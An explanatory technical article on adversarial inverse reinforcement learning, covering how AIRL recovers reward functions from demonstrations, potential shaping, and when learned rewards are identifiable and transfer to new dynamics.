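# Identifiability and optimality of reward functions recovered by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

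## What is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and how does it work?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that uses recordings of an agent's behaviour to infer a reward function the agent could have been pursuing. The agent is called the expert, and the recordings are called demonstrations. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on small artificial problems and simulated robots.

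In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, and an algorithm finds by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers an unknown reward from an expert's known behaviour. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) does this by training two models against each other. The policy learns to act like the expert, and a classifier, which contains the inferred reward, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

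### Why learn a reward at all

Imitating an expert's behaviour does not require learning a reward function. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to the expert's recorded choices like any other prediction model. It has a known weakness, which is that a small mistake carries the policy into states that the demonstrations barely cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Better imitation methods exist, though, and researchers judge many IRL algorithms on the resulting actions anyway. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) therefore ask why someone who only wants to imitate the expert should learn a reward function, since it does not directly specify how to act.

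Fu and colleagues argue for recovering a reward, rather than just a policy, because one can optimise the reward again in an environment the expert never saw, and because it is evidence about the expert's intentions. A policy records what to do in the circumstances of the demonstrations. If a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg, the recorded choices may be wrong, and the policy doesn't show what they were meant to achieve.

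Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its older counterpart in economics, which has much the same motive. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. In machine learning, researchers used IRL, though not AIRL specifically, to fit a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and optimising it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

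### States, rewards and soft-optimal behaviour

At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s′. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy. The reward is a function r(s, a), or r(s) if it depends only on the state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

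An agent that simply maximised its expected reward would take the best action every time, and real demonstrations rarely look like that. AIRL and its relatives assume instead that the expert's policy is soft-optimal. Such a policy maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus an entropy bonus,

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)) ) ],

where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Better actions are then likelier, but none has probability zero. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the bonus makes it possible to treat an expert's poor choices as random mistakes. Without it, a single slip could rule out every reward except trivial ones.

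Three quantities describe the soft-optimal policy for a given reward. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus everything obtainable afterwards, the soft value V(s) is the expected reward plus entropy obtainable from state s, and the soft advantage A(s, a) measures how far an action falls below that value. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

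V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

π(a | s) = exp A(s, a)

The last line is the one to remember, because it makes the soft advantage the logarithm of the policy.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the "log-sum-exp" in the second line. In a fixed state where each action a is worth x_a, the agent picks probabilities q_a to maximise Σ q_a x_a + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero gives x_a − log q_a − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. So q_a is proportional to exp x_a, and substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp x_a. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0, V is log(e + 1), about 1.31. The soft advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, and the agent takes the better action 73 per cent of the time.

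Kang also proves that, for a fixed reward, each application of the first two equations multiplies any error by at most γ. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, and each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy.

These equations fix the temperature, which is the weight on the entropy bonus, at 1. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the general version with a temperature α. As α goes to zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum over actions and the usual theory of optimal behaviour applies. Dividing the reward by α has the same effect as changing the temperature, so fixing it at 1 loses no generality. With the temperature fixed, the size of a reward matters as well as its shape. For example, multiplying every reward by ten tends to make the soft-optimal policy much less random.

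Kang shows that the equations for an agent who chooses randomly also describe an agent who always picks the best action but whose payoffs include Gumbel-distributed random shocks that only the agent sees. The second account is the standard model in the economics literature. No quantity of recorded states and actions can distinguish the two.

### The likelihood problem and its normalising constant

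Once each reward implies a definite policy, one can ask which reward makes the demonstrations most probable. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, does exactly this. Give the reward adjustable parameters θ, let π_θ be the soft-optimal policy for r_θ, and choose θ to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under π_θ. Gleave and Toyer reduce the logarithm of that likelihood to a compact form. Since log π_θ = Q − V, and Q contains the discounted value of the next state, the value terms along a trajectory cancel in pairs until only the first remains:

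log-likelihood = E_expert [ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − V_θ(s_0) + constant.

(The cancellation assumes that next states in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics predict, which is only approximately true of a finite sample.) The first term favours rewards that are high where the expert went. The second subtracts the soft value of the starting state, so a reward that is high everywhere has no advantage.

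V_θ(s_0) is where the difficulty lies. In the simplest case, with no discounting and deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p_θ(τ) = exp( Σ_t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ) / Z_θ,

and the normalising constant Z_θ = exp V_θ(s_0) is a sum over every trajectory the environment permits. Four actions and fifty steps already give about 10^30 of them. In a small, fully known environment one can avoid the enumeration by solving the soft Bellman equations backwards from the final step. That requires a table of all states and a formula for the dynamics, and for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown physics neither is available. The constant also changes whenever θ does. Computing it amounts to solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so exact likelihood maximisation would mean solving one for every small adjustment of the reward.

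Assuming deterministic dynamics helped researchers extend the approach to high-dimensional observations, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). So did importance sampling, which the guided cost learning algorithm uses to estimate Z_θ. The algorithm draws trajectories from a distribution q that is easy to sample, then averages the weights exp r_θ(τ) / q(τ). If q seldom produces trajectories with high reward, a few enormous weights dominate the average and the estimate is very noisy. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between adjusting the reward and using reinforcement learning to train q to do well on the current reward. Researchers working on image generation had already arrived at this arrangement of two models trained in alternation, though in a different way.

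### From GANs to GAIL to AIRL

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed training two models against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs the probability D(x) that image x is real. Training alternates between raising the discriminator's accuracy and changing the generator to lower it. If real images have density p(x) and generated ones q(x), the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), because a·log y + b·log(1 − y) is largest at y = a / (a + b). The generator does best when q equals p. At this global optimum, D is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator can do no better than guess. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are appealing because they don't require computing a normalising constant.

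Ho and Ermon carried the idea over to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They replaced images with state-action pairs. Every policy visits such pairs with characteristic discounted frequencies, its occupancy measure, and no two policies share the same one, so a learner whose frequencies match the expert's has the expert's policy. In GAIL a discriminator learns to separate the expert's pairs from the learner's, and the learner's policy improves by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as its cost. With the best possible discriminator, the policy is minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a gap that closes only when they coincide. (Ho and Ermon train D towards 1 on the learner's pairs. AIRL uses the opposite labelling.)

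On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert for every number of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of expert performance. But GAIL does not recover a reward function. At the global optimum, its discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action, so the output cannot be used to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, saw how to keep the reward. An image generator usually cannot report the probability of its own output, but a policy can, since it consists of probabilities. So there is no need for the discriminator to learn the q in p / (p + q). One can fill in its known value and let the discriminator learn only the other half. Written with a learned function f of the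 whole trajectory, their discriminator is

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + π(τ) ),

where π(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the current policy. Whatever that policy is, this D is at its best when exp f(τ) equals the expert's own trajectory density, so f carries information about the expert even when D is 1/2 everywhere. Finn and colleagues also argued that training this discriminator amounts to maximum-entropy IRL by importance sampling, a claim that AIRL later took over in modified form.

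Their proposal was theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, learning from whole trajectories worked poorly because the estimates were noisy and the discriminator overfitted easily. On a simulated four-legged robot, with 50 demonstrations, the trajectory-level method scored 461 on average, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. AIRL keeps the filled-in policy but learns from state-action pairs, as GAIL does, and scored 1,239 on the same task.

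### The AIRL loop

AIRL's discriminator, in its basic form, is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

Here f is a learned function, usually a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Training starts with a set of expert trajectories, an untrained policy and an untrained f, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
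2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate the expert's pairs (label 1) from the policy's (label 0). Only f changes in this step; π enters as a known number.
3. Give each pair the reward log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to step 1.

The reward in step 3 simplifies. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the ratio D / (1 − D) is exp f / π, and its logarithm is

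log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so step 4 is the earlier soft-optimal control problem with f as the reward. The −log π term supplies the entropy bonus, so it doesn't need to be added separately.

For example, suppose that f = log 0.5 for some action and that the policy currently takes it with probability 0.2. Then D = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, so the discriminator classifies the action as more likely to be the expert's, and the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the policy raises the probability to 0.5, D falls to 1/2 and the reward to zero. Above 0.5 the reward is negative, so the reward pushes the probability towards 0.5 from either side.

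Because AIRL classifies state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, its classifier also picks up how often the expert and the policy visit each state. AIRL's D contains the policy's action probabilities but no term for these visiting frequencies. By the GAN formula, the best unrestricted f for a given policy is log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy, plus the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visiting frequency to the policy's. The best f therefore depends on the current policy until the visiting frequencies agree, whereas the best f in Finn and colleagues' version does not.

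Some practical choices matter for interpreting later results. Fu and colleagues trained the simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. They set the entropy weight to 0.1 on three of those tasks, although the derivation uses 1. They found that a reward trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds.

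### Separating the reward from the route

A function f(s, a) with no restrictions is enough for imitation, but it tends to score actions by whether the expert would take them in the training environment. (At the global optimum it equals the expert's soft advantage.) That is close to a policy in another notation, and it would be a poor guide once a wall has moved. Fu and colleagues therefore build f out of two learned functions:

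f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state and is meant to represent the reward. The function h is meant to represent the soft value, which depends on both the dynamics and the expert's reward. The terms γh(s′) − h(s) have the form of potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy.

The reason for this shape is visible in the soft Bellman equations. If the true reward is state-only and each action leads to one definite next state, the expert's soft advantage is

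A(s, a) = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s),

which matches f term by term, with g in the place of r and h in the place of V. Take a maze that pays a reward of 1 for each step spent at the exit and nothing elsewhere. Ideally g comes out higher at the exit and level across the rest of the maze, while h rises towards the exit, so that a step in the right direction scores better than a step in the wrong one. If the walls then move, h is out of date but g is still correct. One throws h away, along with the old policy and the discriminator, and trains a new policy on g.

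Whether g can be called the expert's reward depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the data determine the reward at all. Many rewards might fit the expert's policy even if it were known exactly, and no algorithm can recover information that the behaviour does not contain. The second is whether g recovers that reward at the global optimum of AIRL's training, which depends on the form of the discriminator and on the dynamics. The match above assumed deterministic dynamics. The third is whether training reaches the global optimum. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL is not guaranteed to do so in general, and *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) lists instability and mode collapse, in which a learner reproduces only part of the variety in its data, among the problems that GAIL and AIRL inherited from adversarial training.

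## Which reward functions explain the same behaviour?

If a researcher could watch the expert forever in a finite environment where every state keeps recurring, they could find the exact policy and dynamics by counting. The share of visits to state s on which the expert takes action a converges to π(a | s), and the share of those occasions that lead to s′ converges to T(s′ | s, a). In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the policy and dynamics are known exactly and ask what can still be unknown about the reward. More data of the same kind cannot resolve this remaining uncertainty.

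A reward is identifiable if no other reward would have produced the same unlimited data. Identifiability depends on the assumptions (here, a soft-optimal expert with a known discount factor and temperature) and the kind of data, not on the algorithm. An algorithm may still return one of several rewards that fit equally well, but which one it returns depends on its design.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. The data suffice for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in that use. For a learned reward, three standards are worth separating, from the loosest to the strictest:

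1. It yields the expert's policy in the training environment. This is enough for imitation.
2. It yields the same policy as the true reward under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues call such a reward disentangled, and it is what one needs if a wall may move.
3. It equals the true reward up to a constant.

In a discounted problem that never ends, a reward that meets the third standard also meets the second. Adding c to every reward raises every soft value by c/(1 − γ) and doesn't change the differences in value between actions, so behaviour alone can never reveal c. But a reward can meet the second standard without meeting the third, because of potential shaping.

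### Potential shaping

Programmers often add extra reward to help an agent learn faster, but this can change what it learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that should ride to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gets more reward by riding in circles than by arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw a version of this in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

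The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for the change in potential. A step back then costs whatever the step forward earned, and circles earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as r, whatever the potential and whatever the dynamics. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is also safe. Without some knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to be.

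That theorem is about agents who always take a best action. Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for soft-optimal policies, and the proof is short. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for r, and try Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the solution for r′. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, it comes out of the log-sum-exp:

V′(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) − Φ(s) ) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Putting this into the other Bellman equation gives

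E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( V(s′) − Φ(s′) ) | s, a ] = E[ r + γV(s′) | s, a ] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The guess therefore satisfies both equations, and since they have only one solution, the guess is that solution. The soft advantage Q′ − V′ equals Q − V, so the policy is the same. The argument doesn't assume a particular T, so it holds under all dynamics.

In undiscounted problems that end (γ = 1), the potential at the end state must be zero, as Klassen notes. The shaping terms along a trajectory cancel in pairs, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The first potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the last may depend on its choices. If an episode could end in either of two states with different potentials, shaping would give the agent extra reward for finishing in the one with the higher potential.

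Klassen also points out that the true value function would be an especially helpful potential. In the soft version, setting Φ = V makes V′ zero everywhere. The immediate reward for an action then includes all its long-run consequences, so the agent no longer has to plan. The shaped reward, averaged over next states, is the soft advantage. This reward is convenient for training an agent, but it hides the person's goal when one is trying to explain their behaviour.

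### All the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert

Potential shaping gives some of the rewards that share a policy. For a soft-optimal expert it is possible to write down all of them. By the soft Bellman equations,

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[ V(s′) | s, a ] − V(s).

Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[ V(s′) | s, a ].

Every reward that explains the expert has this form, with V its own soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, which is the more surprising half: one can pick any function V at all, and the formula returns a reward for which V is the soft value and π the soft-optimal policy. To check, add γE[V(s′) | s, a] to both sides. The left becomes Q(s, a) and the right becomes log π(a | s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of the right-hand side over actions is V(s) + log Σ_a π(a | s), and the probabilities sum to one, so the result is V(s), as the Bellman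 equations require. Their solution is unique, so V is the soft value function for this reward. (The formula needs every probability to be positive, which is true of any soft-optimal policy.)

The policy therefore carries no information about V, and the ambiguity is exactly one free number per state. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, leaving n undetermined. Fu and colleagues used random test problems with 16 states and 4 actions, for which the expert's exact policy provides 48 equations for 64 unknown rewards.

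The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives r = log π. It describes an expert who never looks ahead and likes each action to the degree that the policy favours it. Another choice of V might describe an expert who cares about a single distant state and tolerates the steps needed to reach it. Someone who walks to the station every morning may want to catch a train or may enjoy the walk. Watching more mornings won't tell us which, but watching the same person under different dynamics or with a different discount factor might.

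The reward would be much harder to identify if the expert always took the best action. A constant reward would explain this behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Cao and colleagues note that even if the expert's action is assumed to be the only best one, it could have any positive reward, with zero for all other actions. The expert's choices show which action is best but not by how much. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it takes each one reveals the difference. If it takes one action 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent, the first has a soft advantage about 1 higher, since log(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1.

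This information is only as reliable as the model of how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or random in exactly the way the model assumes. Under this model, a person who picks the worse action out of habit would look like someone who values it.

### What fixes the scale

The formula above also settles the size of the reward, but only because it takes the temperature to be 1. For a general temperature α it becomes

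r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[ V(s′) | s, a ],

where V is now the soft value at that temperature. If α is known, doubling the reward changes the policy, and the demonstrations would show it. Gleave and Toyer point out that the change is roughly, though not exactly, a doubling of the soft advantages. In the choice between actions worth 1 and 0, multiplying both rewards by ten raises the probability of the better one from 73 to 99.995 per cent.

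If the temperature α is unknown, demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward, because they determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. Fixing the temperature at 1 sets the unit of reward, and this unit can differ between experts. If two drivers have identical aims but one acts less randomly, the method will assign that driver a scaled-up version of the other's reward, as if that driver cared more about everything.

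The scale of the reward matters for some uses. An agent that always takes the best action behaves the same under r and 10r, but a soft-optimal agent does not. Scale also matters when a designer adds a hand-written term to the learned reward, such as a penalty for using energy, because it changes the balance between the two terms.

### Swapping two destinations

A small example shows why a reward can meet the first standard but fail the second. From a start state S, action L leads to X and action R leads to Y. The reward is 1 in X and 0 in S and Y. The episode ends after X or Y, and γ = 1. Only one action is available in X and in Y, so the policy has no entropy there, and V(X) = 1 and V(Y) = 0.

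At S, L is therefore worth 1 and R is worth 0, as in the earlier two-action choice. To three decimal places, the soft value of S is 1.313, the soft advantages are −0.313 for L and −1.313 for R, and the expert picks L with probability 0.731.

A new agent trained on the soft advantage as its reward receives −0.313 for L and −1.313 for R at S. At X and Y it receives 0, because the action there has probability 1 and log 1 = 0. This reward is the V = 0 solution, and it reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. The state-only reward also reproduces it, so no demonstration from this environment could distinguish the two rewards.

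If the destinations are then swapped, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X, the state-only reward becomes 0 for L and 1 for R, and an agent trained on it now prefers R. The advantage is still higher for L, although L now leads to the worse destination. An agent trained on the advantage still picks L with probability 0.731, so its average true reward is 0.269, compared with 0.731 for the agent trained on the state-only reward.

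This result is consistent with the shaping theorem, under which shaping is safe for all dynamics. The advantage is the true reward shaped by V, but its safety under new dynamics depends on how it is stored. Stored as a function of the transition, it is r(s) + V(s′) − V(s), with V fixed at its old values. After the swap, L leads to Y and earns 0 + 0 − 1.313, while R leads to X and earns 0 + 1 − 1.313, so the preference correctly moves to R.

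| Reward used to train the new agent | Probability of L before the swap | Probability of L after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward r(s) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Soft advantage stored by state and action | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Soft advantage stored as r(s) + V(s′) − V(s) | 0.731 | 0.269 |

The failure in the second row occurs because the reward for each action depends on where that action led under the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues make the same point more generally. Suppose a learner stores r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s) as a function of state and action, where T(s, a) is the old destination. If the dynamics change, the stored terms no longer have the form of potential shaping.

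### Rewards that depend on the next state

Letting a learner's reward depend on the next state does not guarantee the result in the third row. The demonstrations contain no transition from S to Y via L, so an unrestricted function of (s, a, s′) could assign that transition any value. The advantage in the third row was correct because the formula used to compute it already contained the true reward.

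Skalse and colleagues analyse this freedom in general. Soft-optimal behaviour depends on the reward only through its average over next states, E[r(s, a, s′) | s, a]. One can therefore raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing behaviour, provided the average stays the same, and one can change the reward of an impossible transition freely. Skalse and colleagues call such changes S′-redistribution (next-state redistribution) and prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward exactly up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. They also relate this result to results for other kinds of data, including the human comparisons between pairs of behaviours that researchers often use to train reward models.

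| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Soft Q-function | Next-state redistribution |
| Soft-optimal policy | Next-state redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories of a soft-optimal expert | The same, plus any change to transitions that the expert cannot reach |
| Ordinary optimal policy that uses all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
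| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with one common potential for all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, for the same reason that a soft-optimal expert is more informative than a perfect one. In the noise model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, so the error rate measures the gap. If a person prefers a single transition to an empty fragment with probability p, the reward for that transition is log(p/(1 − p)) at temperature 1. An error-free judge would reveal only whether the reward was positive.

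Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays fixed. For example, a soft-optimal expert's policy is enough to work out an optimal policy for the same environment. The ambiguity can do harm when the reward is transferred to an environment with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, we can choose any average reward for each state and action whose outcome probabilities differ, and some reward function will have those averages under the new dynamics while still fitting the training data perfectly.

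Rewards that give an action the same average in training can give it any average in a new environment where the outcome probabilities differ. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability during training, and its average reward is 1. If x and y are the rewards for the two outcomes, the training data require 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. In the new environment the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so an average of 10 there requires 0.6x + 0.4y = 10. Both equations hold when x = 46 and y = −44. A solution exists for any other average, and for any change in the probabilities, however small, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations. The demonstrations do not rule out such a reward, although no sensible algorithm would look for it.

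This result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on state and action, next-state redistribution is impossible. Skalse and colleagues suggest that in most environments this restriction also rules out some potential shaping. For a soft-optimal expert, though, the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that one free number per state always remains. The restriction does not exclude the average E[V(s′) | s, a], because that average is a function of state and action. In the L/R problem, for example, a state-action reward fits perfectly but fails after the swap.

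### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues conclude that a learner with demonstrations from one environment should look for a state-only reward. They support this with a theorem that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only. Suppose the true reward is state-only and the learned reward can depend on both state and action. Under some dynamics, all the actions in a state lead to the same next state. The true reward then makes the agent indifferent between those actions, and the learned reward can match this only if it is the same for each action.

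As worded, however, the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is false for those rewards. By the shaping theorem, the reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives the same soft-optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, but it is not state-only unless Φ is constant. A state-only form is therefore a convenient way to get a disentangled reward, but not the only way.

The restriction does remove a great deal of ambiguity. If r(s) is to be the same for every action, the formula for the solution set requires that, for any two actions a and b in state s,

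log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ( E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − E[ V(s′) | s, b ] ).

If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's relative preference for an action must come entirely from where that action leads. With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) independent conditions on the n entries of the value function V, so for many policies no V satisfies them all. For example, if two actions have identical consequences and the expert takes one of them nine times out of ten, no state-only reward can explain the behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some V satisfies these conditions.

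When a solution exists, it need not be unique. In the L/R problem, the equation gives V(X) − V(Y) = 1, so r(X) − r(Y) = 1. This excludes the advantage and gives the correct result for the swap. But the reward at S can be any number a, and the rewards at X and Y can be b + 1 and b for any b, because every episode passes through S once and then through exactly one of X and Y. The data therefore don't determine the two constants a and b. Whether only one constant remains undetermined depends on how the environment connects its states, which the decomposability condition addresses.

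Adding even a single constant to the rewards can change behaviour in a problem that ends. Suppose the new environment adds a third action at S that ends the episode at once. Under the true reward, a soft-optimal agent takes it 21 per cent of the time. Adding 3 to the rewards of S, X and Y lowers this to 1.3 per cent, because an agent that leaves early now gives up an additional reward of 3. The constant would leave behaviour unchanged only if it also applied to the end state, whose reward is zero by convention.

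## What reward does the method recover if training reaches its global optimum?

At the global optimum, the learned policy π equals the expert's policy π_E, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. Whether training gets that far is a separate problem. If it does, a short argument by Fu and colleagues gives the learned function f exactly. Both policies now produce each state-action pair equally often, so the best classifier outputs 1/2 for every pair:

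exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π_E(a | s) ) = 1/2.

This requires exp f(s, a) = π_E(a | s), and therefore

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

The equation holds for any expert on the state-action pairs it visits. If the expert is also soft-optimal for some reward, then log π_E is the soft advantage for that reward, so f equals that advantage on those pairs.

### Why the policy has no reason to move

An equilibrium is a point at which neither model can do better by changing on its own. The discriminator is already the best possible classifier. The policy maximises the discounted sum of f − log π, and with f = log π_E this becomes

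E_π [ Σ_t γ^t ( log π_E(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ] = − E_π [ Σ_t γ^t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_E(· | s_t) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore never above zero, and the policy reaches zero only by copying the expert in every state it visits. In the earlier example, the expert picks L with probability 0.731. A policy that chose evenly between L and R would lose 0.120 in that state, and one that always picked L would lose 0.313, even though L is the better action.

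With an unrestricted f, there is no other equilibrium, provided that both policies can reach the same states. Against any policy π, the best f is log π_E plus log(d_E/d), where d_E and d are the frequencies with which the expert and π visit the state. Up to a positive factor, the objective for π is then minus the divergence between its state-action frequencies and the expert's, which is zero or less. Replacing π with π_E while holding f fixed changes the objective to KL(d_E ‖ d), which is zero or more. The replacement therefore improves the objective unless π already behaves like the expert.

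### What GAIL lacks at the same point

GAIL's discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere at its optimum, but no reward can be recovered from it. When D is 1/2, the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), are zero. GAIL learns the log-odds as a single function, so that function is zero for every state and action. In AIRL the log-odds are f − log π, where log π is known, so f must equal log π.

This means f contains no information beyond the policy. Kang points out that economists already extract the same quantity from how often people choose each action. One could also obtain it by training a policy with GAIL and taking the policy's logarithm.

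The reward log π_E is the V = 0 solution from the previous section, so it is enough for imitation but doesn't transfer. Fu and colleagues saw this in their random 16-state problems, where AIRL with an action-dependent reward recovered a shaped advantage. A policy trained on that advantage under new dynamics did only marginally better than a random policy.

### The recovery theorem

To get a transferable reward, one has to split the advantage into the part that comes from r and the part that comes from V. Gleave and Toyer restate the theorem under which AIRL's structured discriminator achieves this. It needs five assumptions:

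1. The expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward r(s), with the temperature fixed at 1 and a known discount factor above zero.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. The dynamics meet the decomposability condition, which requires that all states be linked by chains of pairs that share a possible predecessor.
4. The discriminator uses f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), with g and h flexible enough to represent r and V.
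5. Training has reached the global optimum, so f equals the soft advantage on every possible transition.

The conclusion is that g equals r plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. To prove it, start from assumption 5. On every possible transition from s to s′,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let δ = g − r be the error in the reward and Δ = h − V the error in the value. Subtracting the right side from the left and rearranging gives

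γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right side depends on the current state but not on the action. If one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, then Δ(x) = Δ(y). If y and z share some other predecessor, then Δ(y) = Δ(z), and so Δ(x) = Δ(z) as well. By assumption 3, chains like this one connect all the states, so Δ is the same number c everywhere. Putting c back into the equation gives δ(s) = c − γc, and therefore

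h(s) = V(s) + c,

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

Kang gives the constants in this form. With these constants, the reward g can be nearly right when the value h is far off. At γ = 0.99, an error of 10 in h comes with an error of 0.1 in g.

Gleave and Toyer also prove a companion theorem about the data alone. Under deterministic, decomposable dynamics, any two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by a constant. The proof is essentially the same, because at the optimum h is the soft value function of g. Setting f = log π_E and rearranging gives

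g(s) = log π_E(a | s) + h(s) − γh(s′),

which is the general formula for a reward that explains the expert, with h in the place of V. So under deterministic dynamics g always reproduces the expert's policy in the training environment, whether or not the states are linked. The links matter for whether any other state-only reward does so too. Cao and colleagues prove that they settle the matter completely: under deterministic dynamics, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

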